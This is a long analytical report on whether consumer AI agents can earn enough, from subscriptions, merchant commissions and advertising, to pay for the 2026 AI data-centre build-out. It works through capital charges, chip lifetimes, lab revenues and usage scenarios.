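Advertising can reach the other 92%, but it earns much less per person. Google made about $198 billion from search advertising in 2024 on more than 5 trillion searches, or just under four cents a search. In mid-2025, ChatGPT's users sent an average of 3.6 messages a day, and about one in five sought information. If each of those messages earned as much as a Google search, the average user would bring in $0.86 a month. That would easily cover chatbot answers from a small model but leave little for errands.

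OpenAI may take years to reach Google's rate, if it ever does. It started testing ads in ChatGPT only in February 2026, for American users on the Free and Go plans. The test excluded Plus and Pro, the plans that now include dots, so people with an agent didn't see the ads.

Meta has a much stronger advertising business behind its agent. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $64.60 billion and an average of 3.64 billion daily users across Meta's apps. That is about $5.90 a month per daily user, nearly all of it from advertising. Meta earns far more per American user than its world average, and Muse is available only in the United States and Canada. This income also has to pay for Instagram and WhatsApp, but it lets Meta offer a free agent for years without making money on it.

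Merchants could pay through a take rate, the share of a purchase's value that the company brokering it keeps. Meta plans to earn money from Muse this way. At an illustrative 2%, one purchase at Muse's reported average of about $200 would bring in $4. One such purchase a month would more than cover three tasks a day at the lower cost, though payment fees could reduce the $4.

However, most tasks don't end in a purchase. About 1% of requests to Perplexity's Comet agent in 2025 involved buying or booking. If that share held, each purchase would have to pay for 100 tasks. At $0.25 a task, that is $25, or 12.5% of a $200 purchase, which few shops could afford. If each task cost one-seventh as much, it would be 1.8%. Muse's users probably buy more often than Comet's did, since shopping is their most common use, so Meta might manage with a smaller percentage of each purchase.

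A take rate also ties the revenue of the agent's maker to commissions rather than to how much the agent helps the user. Cancelling a gym membership or claiming food assistance could be worth hundreds of dollars to the user but earn Meta nothing. And if one shop offers a 10% commission and another offers 2%, the agent's maker earns $11 on a $110 pair of headphones from the first but only $2 on an equally good $100 pair from the second. Users would have to trust the company to ignore the difference in commission.

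### Who sees the ads when an agent does the reading?

Agents could reduce the advertising revenue that might help pay for them. Someone comparing hotels might run five searches and open ten pages, with ads on most of them. An agent can read the same pages without anyone seeing an ad. Advertisers who pay per click won't want to pay for an agent's clicks unless those clicks lead to sales.

Losing those five searches would cost Google 20 cents at the average of four cents each, but income varies widely between searches. Many earn nothing, while advertisers can pay several dollars for one click from a person choosing insurance. Long comparisons, such as choosing insurance, are also among the tasks most worth delegating. Agents could therefore take over a small share of searches and, with them, a much larger share of the advertising income.

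Agents threaten Google's ad business more than Meta's. People scroll through Instagram for fun, and they won't stop because an agent can find them a hotel. But a Google agent that found hotels well would take attention away from Google's own search ads.

Ads could instead move to where the user still looks, such as the agent's shortlist or its approval request. A sponsored hotel on a shortlist of three might be worth more to an advertiser than dozens of banners, but the user might not notice that it had displaced a better hotel. The experiments with sponsored e-books suggest that this kind of promotion works.

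Sellers may not buy those placements if they can already sway the agent with a flattering sentence on a product page, which earns the agent's maker nothing.

Agents complete so few purchases that their effect on advertising must still be tiny. If it grows, it should show up first in travel and insurance, where people would click on fewer ads while searching as much as before.

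## How much must the AI build-out earn?

An agent's revenue has to cover its inference cost and help pay for the data centre it runs in. By the rough arithmetic below, each $1 trillion of AI equipment must bring in $300 billion to $440 billion a year from customers if it stays useful for five to ten years, and more if its useful life is shorter. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest AI labs, were together earning about $108 billion a year in autumn 2026.

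### What the big companies are spending

Five American companies do much of the building. The table's figures for the first four come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Oracle's forecast comes from its September earnings call, as reported by 龙 in *甲骨文电话会*.

| Company | Capital spending, latest quarter | Forecast for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | about $220bn |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4bn | $195–205bn |
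| Microsoft | $45.2bn | about $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $135–145bn |
| Oracle | $28.5bn | $90–95bn |

The first four spent 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025, and they expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Adding Oracle brings the total above $800 billion, although its financial year runs from June to May. Fitzgerald thinks the first four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

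Some of this money isn't spent on AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud business, AWS, accounted for only 65% of its spending in the quarter. At that rate, about $77 billion of Amazon's yearly total is spent outside AWS. Subtracting that leaves roughly $750 billion for the five companies.

The total also leaves out some AI data centres. Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and it will rent the finished buildings, so most of that cost won't appear in its capital spending. The table excludes smaller cloud companies and Chinese firms.

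The spending has used up most of the companies' spare cash. The first four had $62 billion left after capital spending in the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Alphabet spent 21% more on equipment and buildings than its operations brought in during the third quarter, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026)). Alphabet could survive a bad investment, since it made a $26.2 billion profit. Oracle is less able to absorb a loss because it has $125 billion of debt (凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026)).

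### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay

Anthropic, which makes Claude, listed $895.4 billion of commitments in an amended filing for its stock market launch. A further amendment on 10 November raised the figure to $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Of the earlier total, $213.8 billion was conditional or could be terminated, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

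The next year's payments slightly exceed Anthropic's current revenue of $68 billion a year, based on $17.0 billion in the third quarter (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). So Anthropic has to keep growing just to pay for computing it has already ordered. It has grown very fast, with more revenue in the third quarter than in the first two combined. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers can leave at any time, while its computing commitments last for years.

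OpenAI is a private company, so its figures mostly come from investor documents and people who have seen them. In February it told investors to expect a computing bill of around $600 billion, and by July the figure had risen to $856 billion (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) gives $750 billion of commitments through 2030. The $856 billion and $750 billion totals may measure different things, such as planned spending and signed contracts.

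OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion and its operating loss, including stock-based pay, was about $13.5 billion, so its costs were roughly $2.35 for every dollar of revenue.

Investors have been slow to cover the difference. OpenAI has scaled back its latest funding round to $20 billion, which would last about six months at the 2027 rate, and has given investors more time to commit. Borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because the major agencies haven't rated its credit. Its plan depends on revenue tripling from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027, an average of $26 billion a quarter. That is more than two and a half times its revenue in the third quarter of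 2026.

### Counting the same servers twice

Headline figures sometimes include both the labs' commitments and the cloud companies' spending, which counts many of the same servers twice. Suppose Google spends $30 billion on servers and rents them to Anthropic for $50 billion over five years. Google reports $30 billion of capital spending and Anthropic reports a $50 billion commitment. Adding the two gives $80 billion, but only $30 billion was spent on servers. Anthropic's customers have to provide the $50 billion, and Google uses part of it to recover its $30 billion.

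The overlap is large. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the capacity unused (Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). OpenAI is an Oracle customer and trained GPT-6 Astra at Oracle's Abilene site in Texas.

Commitments and capital spending also cover different periods. Alphabet's own commitments for future equipment, leases and energy total $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031 (Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Much of that sum will become capital spending in later years, so adding it to each year's spending would also count that part twice.

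To avoid this, the rest of the arithmetic starts from what the builders spend and leaves out the labs' commitments.

### Turning spending into a yearly bill

A company that spends $1 trillion on data centres in one year doesn't need to earn $1 trillion in that year. It needs enough each year to get the money back, with a return, before the equipment stops being useful. This yearly amount is the capital charge. As a share of the original spending, it is:

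*r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)*

Here *r* is the required yearly return and *n* is the useful life in years. Banks use the same formula for fixed-rate mortgages. At a 10% return over five years, it gives 26.4% of the investment a year, or $264 billion for each $1 trillion. In the first year, $100 billion of that is the return and $164 billion repays the investment. In the second year, the return is due on only the remaining $836 billion, so more of the payment goes towards repayment. The fifth payment repays the last of the investment.

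Operating costs add to the capital charge. Suppose $1 trillion buys data centres that draw 20 gigawatts, at $50 billion a gigawatt. Running them at full power would cost $14 billion a year in electricity, at $80 per megawatt-hour. Staff, repairs and network connections might add 5% of the purchase price, or $50 billion a year. In this example, the capital charge is nearly 20 times the electricity bill, though electricity gets a lot of attention because it limits where companies can build.

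The company selling the chatbot or agent also has to pay its researchers and salespeople. If those costs and its own profit take a quarter of revenue, the other three-quarters has to cover the data centres.

| Useful life | Capital charge per $1tn | Plus operating costs | Revenue needed from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $402bn | $466bn | about $620bn |
| 5 years | $264bn | $328bn | about $440bn |
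| 6 years | $230bn | $294bn | about $390bn |
| 10 years | $163bn | $227bn | about $300bn |

Useful life matters more here than the return investors demand. Raising the return from 10% to 15% adds $34 billion to the five-year charge, while cutting the life from five years to three adds $138 billion.

The parts of a real data centre have different lifetimes. Alphabet spent about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest on data centres with lives of seven to 40 years. If the five companies' $750 billion divides the same way, and the buildings last 20 years on average, the capital charge is about $143 billion a year. With the same operating costs and margin as in the table, customers would have to pay $254 billion a year. If the servers lasted only three years, customers would have to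 pay about $370 billion a year.

That is for one year's spending. Spending in 2027 will bring its own charge, on top of the one for 2026.

### How long does a chip earn money?

Most of the money now goes to short-lived equipment. In the latest quarter, about 75% of Microsoft's capital spending was on short-lived assets such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier (财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026)). Misjudging the useful life of those chips by a year or two therefore changes the bill a lot.

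People who argue about a chip's life often mean different things by it. The accounting life is the period over which a company spreads the chip's cost in its accounts. Writing off $60 billion of servers over six years reduces reported profit by $10 billion a year, and writing them off over three reduces it by $20 billion a year, though the company spends the same cash. The economic life is how long the chip earns enough to be worth keeping. A five-year-old chip may still work perfectly, but if a data centre can't get more electricity, the owner may do better by replacing it with a new one that does more work with the same power.

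Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued in November 2025 that AI chips last two or three years. He estimated that big technology companies, by assuming longer lives, would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The companies themselves disagree about how long their equipment lasts. In 2025 Amazon shortened the accounting life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

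The best evidence of a long useful life for GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, comes from Oracle. Its chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, said in September that every GPU contract that expired in the quarter had been renewed or resold at a 20% higher price. Most of those chips were at least four years old, and 97.9% of Oracle's GPUs were in use. That is hard to reconcile with a useful life of three years. But Oracle has an interest in saying so, and it didn't say how many chips were involved. Companies also bought far fewer GPUs in 2022 than they do now, so the older chips have had little competition from others their age. Chips installed in 2026 will compete with millions of others when they are that old.

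More recent evidence points the other way. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026) summarises a report by The Information that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30% to 40% within a few weeks in late 2026. Burry said that if the report was right, the fall had only just begun.

Lower chip rents have much the same effect as a shorter chip life. A chip that costs $100 has to bring in $26.40 a year, after running costs, for its owner to recover the money over five years at 10%. If that income falls by 35%, to about $17, the owner needs just over nine years.

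The formula also assumes the same income every year, but chips lose value as better ones arrive. If income falls by 20% a year, $1 trillion of equipment with a five-year life has to earn $377 billion in its first year, rather than $264 billion, to make up for lower income later, which falls to $154 billion in the last year.

### What the published estimates assume

Several published estimates of what AI must earn look contradictory, mainly because they count different things.

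David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, wrote *AI's $600B Question* in June 2024. He started with $150 billion, the annual rate that Nvidia's chip sales were expected to reach by the end of that year. He doubled it because chips make up about half of a data centre's cost, then doubled it again to give the companies using the chips a 50% gross margin. The resulting $600 billion is best read as the revenue that one year's chips must bring in over their lifetime. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $3.4 billion at the time, and it now takes in nearly three times that in a quarter.

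In September 2025 Bain estimated that AI would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030. It expected companies to spend $500 billion a year on data centres, and assumed they could sustain that spending only if it was about a quarter of their revenue. Even with generous assumptions about how much money AI would save its customers, Bain expected the industry to fall $800 billion short of that total.

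Two months later, JPMorgan's analysts estimated that the build-out must earn about $650 billion a year, indefinitely, for a 10% return on roughly $5 trillion of investment. That is 13% of the investment each year, which is enough under the capital charge formula only if the assets last about 15 years and cost nothing to run. JPMorgan's figure therefore looks low for spending that goes mostly on chips.

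Applying each method to the same $750 billion shows how much depends on the assumptions.

| Method | What it measures | Result for $750bn of spending |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Yearly revenue for a 10% return | $98bn a year |
| Capital charge plus costs, as above | Yearly revenue with six-year servers | $254bn a year |
| Cahn | Lifetime revenue, here spread over five years | $300bn a year |
| Bain | All revenue of an industry that spends this much every year | $3,000bn a year |

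Bain's figure is much higher partly because an industry that spends $750 billion every year also has to pay for what it built in earlier years, while the other three rows cover a single year's spending.

Spending has already exceeded what some of these estimates assumed. Bain expected $500 billion a year around 2030, and the companies in the table are spending well over that in 2026. Any 2025 estimate based on spending is therefore probably too low now, unless chips last longer than it assumed.

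### AI income so far

OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year at that rate. That is about two-fifths of the $254 billion that the 2026 spending seems to require.

Cloud revenue is harder to use. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, brought in $33.2 billion in the quarter, up 48% (Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*), but that includes revenue from hosting ordinary websites and databases, as well as rent from AI labs. Adding that rent to the labs' own revenue would repeat the double counting, this time on the income side.

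Companies also earn money from AI that they don't report as AI income. Meta uses AI to choose which posts and adverts people see. If better ranking raised its revenue by 5%, Meta would gain about $13 billion a year. Ordinary cloud customers will also pay for part of the new capacity. If these older businesses use a third of that capacity, the 2026 requirement for AI products falls from $254 billion to about $170 billion.

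A cluster earns nothing while it trains a new model, so the cost of training has to be recovered later from the products that use the model. Devoting more capacity to training raises what each hour of chatbot or agent use has to earn.

Revenue could grow very quickly and still fall further behind what the spending requires. Suppose OpenAI meets its forecast of $105 billion in 2027 and Anthropic triples its current revenue rate to $204 billion. Together they would earn $309 billion, more than the yearly revenue needed to justify the 2026 spending. But another $1 trillion of spending in 2027 would add $339 billion to the yearly requirement, and the gap would widen from about $145 billion to about $285 billion. This estimate leaves out other companies' AI income, which would narrow the gap, and everything built before 2026, which would widen it.

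### Too much capacity or too little?

Builders have to spend before customers pay, so a gap between spending and revenue is normal in a fast-growing industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows what its revenue will be. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay.

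For most of 2026, the companies behaved as if they had too little computing capacity. Alphabet told investors in July that it couldn't meet demand, and it agreed to rent GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month (CBINEWS's *Alphabet再上调AI基建支出，股价盘后下跌* (2026)). Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, which turned the previous quarter's $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss. Microsoft did cut its spending forecast by $5 billion, but the cut had little to do with demand and came because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

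The signs of overbuilding are newer. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in late November. In its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers say some AI startups have rented more servers than they need. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 to between $10 and $12 per GPU per hour.

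These signs don't yet prove that demand has weakened. The surplus came partly from a new US export control order, which kept chips in the American market that would otherwise have gone abroad. Elon Musk also said that prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising. But construction delays and expensive borrowing contributed to the surplus too, and borrowing could stay expensive, which would prevent some buyers from renting servers they want.

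Full data centres are also weaker evidence of demand than they seem. OpenAI's investors pay for much of the computing it uses, so its orders reflect investors' optimism as well as customers' willingness to pay. Anthropic's orders are better evidence, because its revenue nearly covered its costs in the third quarter. If OpenAI had to cover its costs from revenue, it would have to raise prices, use less computing or find many more paying customers, and some of the capacity that looks scarce today could become available.

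## How much agent use would pay for it?

Consumer agents would need about 417 million new subscribers at $20 a month to bring in $100 billion a year, which would cover most of the revenue still needed to pay for 2026 data-centre spending. By the earlier arithmetic, customers have to pay about $254 billion a year to cover that spending. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $131 billion, leaving a gap of about $123 billion. OpenAI's revenue is $50 billion, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), and Anthropic's is $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Both figures are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

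### What adds up to $100 billion

| Who pays | What $100 billion a year takes | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 417 million people paying $20 a month | ChatGPT has just over 100 million paying users |
| Merchants | $3.3 trillion of purchases at a 3% take rate | World online retail sales are roughly $7 trillion a year |
| Advertisers | $100 a year for each of a billion users | Google earns about $40 a year per user from search |

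ChatGPT's 100 million paying subscribers include business accounts (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). In February, OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). If the mix hasn't changed, about 85 million of today's subscribers are consumers. Consumers supply about half of OpenAI's revenue, or $5 billion in the third quarter, which is roughly $20 a month each. So $20 a month is a realistic price, but agents would have to attract nearly five times as many consumers as pay for ChatGPT now.

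The United States couldn't supply that many. Elliott and Liu forecast that almost 190 million Americans will use AI tools by 2030. If they all paid an extra $20 a month, the total would be $46 billion a year.

Those payments also have to be new. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that the $20 Plus plan now includes a dot, so an existing subscriber who starts delegating adds to OpenAI's costs but not its income. Someone who moves up from an $8 plan adds $12 a month, and OpenAI would need nearly 700 million such upgrades to reach $100 billion a year. An agent can also bring in money by giving subscribers a reason not to cancel. If it kept 10 million people on Plus for another year, OpenAI would gain $2.4 billion.

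If the money came from merchants, agents would have to broker nearly half of the world's online retail sales. This would be harder for American companies because roughly half of those sales are in China, where they don't offer their agents. Travel and restaurant orders, which retail totals usually leave out, would add a little. At Muse's reported average of about $200 a purchase, a billion people would each need to make about 17 purchases a year through an agent to reach the required sales.

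Current use is far below that. AI handled under 1% of Black Friday payments, according to *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* (송, 2026). Even if agents brokered 1% of world online retail, a 3% commission would bring in only about $2 billion a year.

Some of the commission would also replace income the industry already earns. Google's search advertising revenue equals about 3% of world online retail sales, although much of it comes from insurers, lawyers and other advertisers that aren't shops. A shop that starts paying 3% to agents may well cut its search advertising to afford it. OpenAI would then gain what Google lost, and the two companies together would have no more money to pay for data centres.

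The $40 for Google is based on an assumed five billion search users. Meta earns more, about $70 a year for each daily user of its apps, but an agent has far fewer chances than Instagram to show people adverts.

### Three scenarios

The table combines all three kinds of income and counts only the income that agents add. The inputs are invented, except for the cost of 4 cents a task, which is close to the lower cost used earlier (one-seventh of $0.25). Agents charge a 3% commission, but a third of that replaces income from search advertising, so only 2% of each purchase counts as new income.

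| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using an agent | 100 million | 500 million | 1.5 billion |
| Share who pay extra for it | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Extra payment per month | $10 | $15 | $20 |
| Purchases through the agent, per user per year | $100 | $400 | $1,500 |
| New advertising per non-paying user per year | $1 | $4 | $10 |
| Tasks per user per month | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| *New subscription income* | $0.6bn | $9.0bn | $72.0bn |
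| *New commission* | $0.2bn | $4.0bn | $45.0bn |
| *New advertising* | $0.1bn | $1.8bn | $12.0bn |
| *Inference cost* | −$0.5bn | −$4.8bn | −$43.2bn |
| *Left after inference* | $0.4bn | $10.0bn | $85.8bn |

The middle scenario has about 50 times as many users as set up Muse in its first six weeks, yet it leaves only a tenth of $100 billion. The high scenario has more agent users than ChatGPT has users in total, and they make about a third of the world's online retail purchases through agents. Even then, less than $100 billion is left after inference costs, and that has to cover staff and marketing as well as data centres.

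Deducting the full inference cost is right if companies have to build or rent extra servers for agents, or if agents take up servers that another customer would have paid for, as Grok Bot did at SpaceX. If the servers would otherwise be idle, the deduction is too strict, because the $254 billion requirement already includes the cost of running the 2026 servers and that cost would be counted twice. All $129 billion of revenue in the high scenario would then go towards the requirement, just enough to close the $123 billion gap.

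### Which inputs matter most

Changing one assumption at a time in the middle scenario gives these results.

| Change | Left after inference |
|---|---|
| None | $10.0bn |
| Twice as many users | $20.0bn |
| Twice the paying share | $18.8bn |
| Purchases of $1,500 per user instead of $400 | $21.0bn |
| Twice the advertising per non-paying user | $11.8bn |
| Half the payers would have subscribed to the chatbot anyway | $5.5bn |
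| Three times as many tasks, with no extra income | $0.4bn |
| $0.25 a task instead of 4 cents | −$15.2bn |

The cost of a task matters most because it is very uncertain and can turn the result negative. A hard task like those in OpenAI's LifeVal test might cost $2.86 on a cheaper model, by the earlier estimate. One such task a month for each user would add $17 billion to the middle scenario's costs, more than its total revenue.

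If each task is profitable, the amount of agent use needed depends mainly on how many people pay extra and how much they buy through agents. Advertising makes little difference at these rates. Total profit or loss grows in proportion to the number of users, so when a task costs $0.25, doubling the number of users doubles the loss.

Subscriber growth can also overstate how many people are paying for agents. If OpenAI reports 50 million more subscribers next year, some will have come for the agent and others for more chat or better pictures. A trial that offered the same plan with and without an agent would show how many came for the agent, but OpenAI has little reason to publish one.

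### Do consumers have to pay for it?

Businesses already supply most of the two labs' revenue, and their spending has grown faster than consumers', so the assumption above that consumers have to close the gap may be wrong.

OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third. 凤凰网 reports that enterprise revenue doubled in that time and now makes up about half of the total. Consumer revenue must therefore have grown by about a fifth, from roughly $4.2 billion to $5 billion, and businesses supplied about three-quarters of the total increase. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the increase to new models, steep price cuts and agents that automate work. Most of the quarter came before dots launched, so consumer agents can hardly have contributed.

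Anthropic depends on businesses even more. It earns more than OpenAI, although Emarketer forecasts that only 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT (cited in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*). About 250 customers each pay Anthropic more than $10 million a year, which is more than it would earn from 41,667 people on a $20-a-month plan. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much.

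Much of this money comes from coding agents. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) gives estimates from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. The firm based them on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers and its own market analysis.

| Business spending on AI applications, 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Coding | $34.0bn |
| *of which Claude Code and Codex* | *$24.0bn* |
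| Workplace chatbots | $25.0bn |
| Everything else | $18.3bn |
| Total | $77.3bn |

Claude Code and Codex brought in about $1 billion in 2025. The $24 billion figure from Menlo, an Anthropic investor, looks high for a calendar year. DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) cites a data tracker's estimate that Claude Code's run rate rose from about $2.5 billion in February to $15.1 billion on 10 August. On that path, Claude Code would earn perhaps $12 billion in 2026. To reach Menlo's figure, Codex would have to earn the other $12 billion, about a third of OpenAI's expected revenue for the year. Menlo's figure may be closer to a run rate from late in the year, but even half of it would be far more than consumer agents bring in.

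Workplace agents for people who don't write code earn less. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these users bring in less than $75 a month on average on Claude's enterprise plan. At $75, earning $100 billion a year would take 111 million of them, about a quarter of the consumers needed at $20. Many companies would have to buy seats for most of their office staff, but employers can at least compare the price with wages.

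Published totals for business spending on AI vary too much to settle how much businesses will pay. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four figures for 2025, from Menlo's $37 billion for American businesses to Gartner's forecast of $1,478 billion for all AI spending worldwide. Gartner's total includes hardware, so comparing it with capital spending would count the purchase of a server as income that helps pay for it. Dubach considers $63.2 billion to $72.5 billion the defensible minimum to compare with the big cloud companies' spending.

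The two labs' revenue gives a rough estimate of what consumers pay. OpenAI's $50 billion run rate splits evenly between businesses and consumers. If 80% of Anthropic's $81 billion comes from businesses, then businesses pay the two labs about $90 billion a year and consumers pay about $41 billion.

| Business revenue | Left for consumers, out of $254bn | New consumer income needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $90bn | $164bn (65%) | $123bn |
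| Doubles to $180bn | $74bn (29%) | $33bn |
| Triples to $270bn | None | None |

The $131 billion total is slightly imprecise, because Anthropic counts its sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. The table also leaves out other companies' AI income. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August, when the two labs together earned about $105 billion a year. Some of the difference is double-counted, since a coding startup may pay much of its revenue to Anthropic. The rest would reduce how much revenue has to come from consumers.

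Tripling is plausible, since the two labs' combined run rate grew 3.5-fold between the start of 2026 and August, from $30 billion to $105 billion. But You and Bye warn that coding agents may have caused a temporary surge, and Claude Code's growth had already slowed by August. It grew by 5.2% in four weeks, according to DoNews, which suggests it was running out of programmers to sign up. At that rate it would still nearly double in a year.

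So businesses might pay for the 2026 spending without consumer agents. But another $1 trillion of spending in 2027 would raise the yearly requirement to about $593 billion. If businesses paid $270 billion and consumers still paid $41 billion, the shortfall would be $282 billion, more than three times what consumer agents would bring in after inference costs in the high scenario. If older services such as advertising and ordinary cloud computing used a third of the capacity, the shortfall would drop to about $84 billion, which consumer agents could cover only in the high scenario.

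### What happens when prices fall

Revenue is the price of a task multiplied by the number of tasks. If the cost of a task falls tenfold and competition forces companies to cut prices by the same proportion, people have to delegate ten times as many tasks to keep revenue the same. Revenue falls by 70% if they delegate only three times as many, and triples if they delegate 30 times as many.

Business use has so far grown faster than prices have fallen. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so growth in use must have added about $6 billion.

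A bigger cut could change that balance. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Claude Opus 5, so a customer who switches has to run about two-thirds more tasks to spend the same amount. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* thinks Anthropic can outrun falling prices if use of Claude grows faster than the price per token declines. That is true by definition, but it is uncertain how long customers can keep finding more work for Claude.

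A software company can have an agent write more tests, fix old bugs and try several versions of a feature. A household has fewer useful tasks to add. In the middle scenario, each user delegates 20 tasks a month, and a tenfold increase would mean nearly seven a day. Only checks that an agent runs in the background are likely to be that frequent, and few people would pay much for most of them.

How much the company gains from cheaper computing depends on how it charges. A 3% commission on a $200 purchase is $6 whether the computing costs 25 cents or 2.5 cents. Advertising income doesn't depend on the cost of computing either, and a $20 subscription stays at $20 until competition lowers it. If the cost of a task in the middle scenario falls tenfold while other prices stay the same, the amount left after paying for inference rises from $10.0 billion to $14.3 billion. If subscription prices also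 fall tenfold, it falls to $6.2 billion instead.

Subscription prices are already falling. OpenAI moved dots from its $100 plan to its $20 plan, so to bring in the same amount, it now needs five times as many people to sign up for the agent. Commissions could fall too if shops can choose between several agents with similar numbers of customers.

### Full data centres can still lose money

Agents could use all the data centres' capacity without earning enough to cover its cost. The data centres funded by 2026 spending cost about $191 billion a year in capital charges and operating costs, before staff and marketing. If computing costs 4 cents a task, the high scenario uses $43 billion of it, or 23% of that capacity. At 25 cents a task, it would use $270 billion, more than those data centres could supply. Companies would then need more servers even though their agents earned less than half of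 what the computing cost.

Free users make this more likely. In the middle scenario, 90% of users pay nothing extra. If they delegate as much as paying users, they account for 90% of the computing but bring in less than 40% of the revenue, even if they also buy as much through the agent.

Greater efficiency can help AI companies but hurt the owners of data centres. If a new model needs a tenth of the computing for each task, the same data centre can handle ten times as many tasks, and some of it will sit idle unless use grows to match. The AI company may be more profitable because it rents fewer servers, while their owner struggles to find customers.

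Long contracts protect data centre owners for a while. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of the $630 billion it has promised under seven large computing deals, so the owners can earn a return even on unused data centres as long as Anthropic can pay.

Anthropic earned less than 70 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, with revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion. Most of that improvement came from business customers, who could pay far more than a household for a few hours of an agent's work.

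## How fast could consumer habits change?

The highest revenue scenario requires 1.5 billion people to use agents, about 150 times as many as set up Meta's Muse in its first six weeks. ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion weekly users in under four years, but people have usually been much slower to trust a new technology with their money.

### Four expectations

On Meta's July 2026 earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg predicted that "billions of people" would each have a personal agent within five years to help with their finances, health, relationships and homes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent*. Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that he also expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps. The extra revenue would help Meta, whose free cash flow had fallen 91% in the quarter covered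 by the call.

Muse's launch was modest by Meta's standards. More than 500,000 people used it in the first week, while Meta's social network Threads reached 100 million users in five days (*Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026)). But Threads was open to people in about 100 countries and needed only an Instagram login, whereas Muse was limited to American adults and isn't much use until they connect their email or bank.

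OpenAI's Sam Altman also wants a product for billions of people, but only "someday", and his company's launch fits the expectation that agents will spread first at work and reach homes slowly. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* describes dots as an agent for work, and OpenAI sold them first to businesses and its highest-paying subscribers. Coding agents have already spread this way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) says they had "exploded in usefulness and popularity" by April, though its forecast concerns the automation of AI research rather than household errands.

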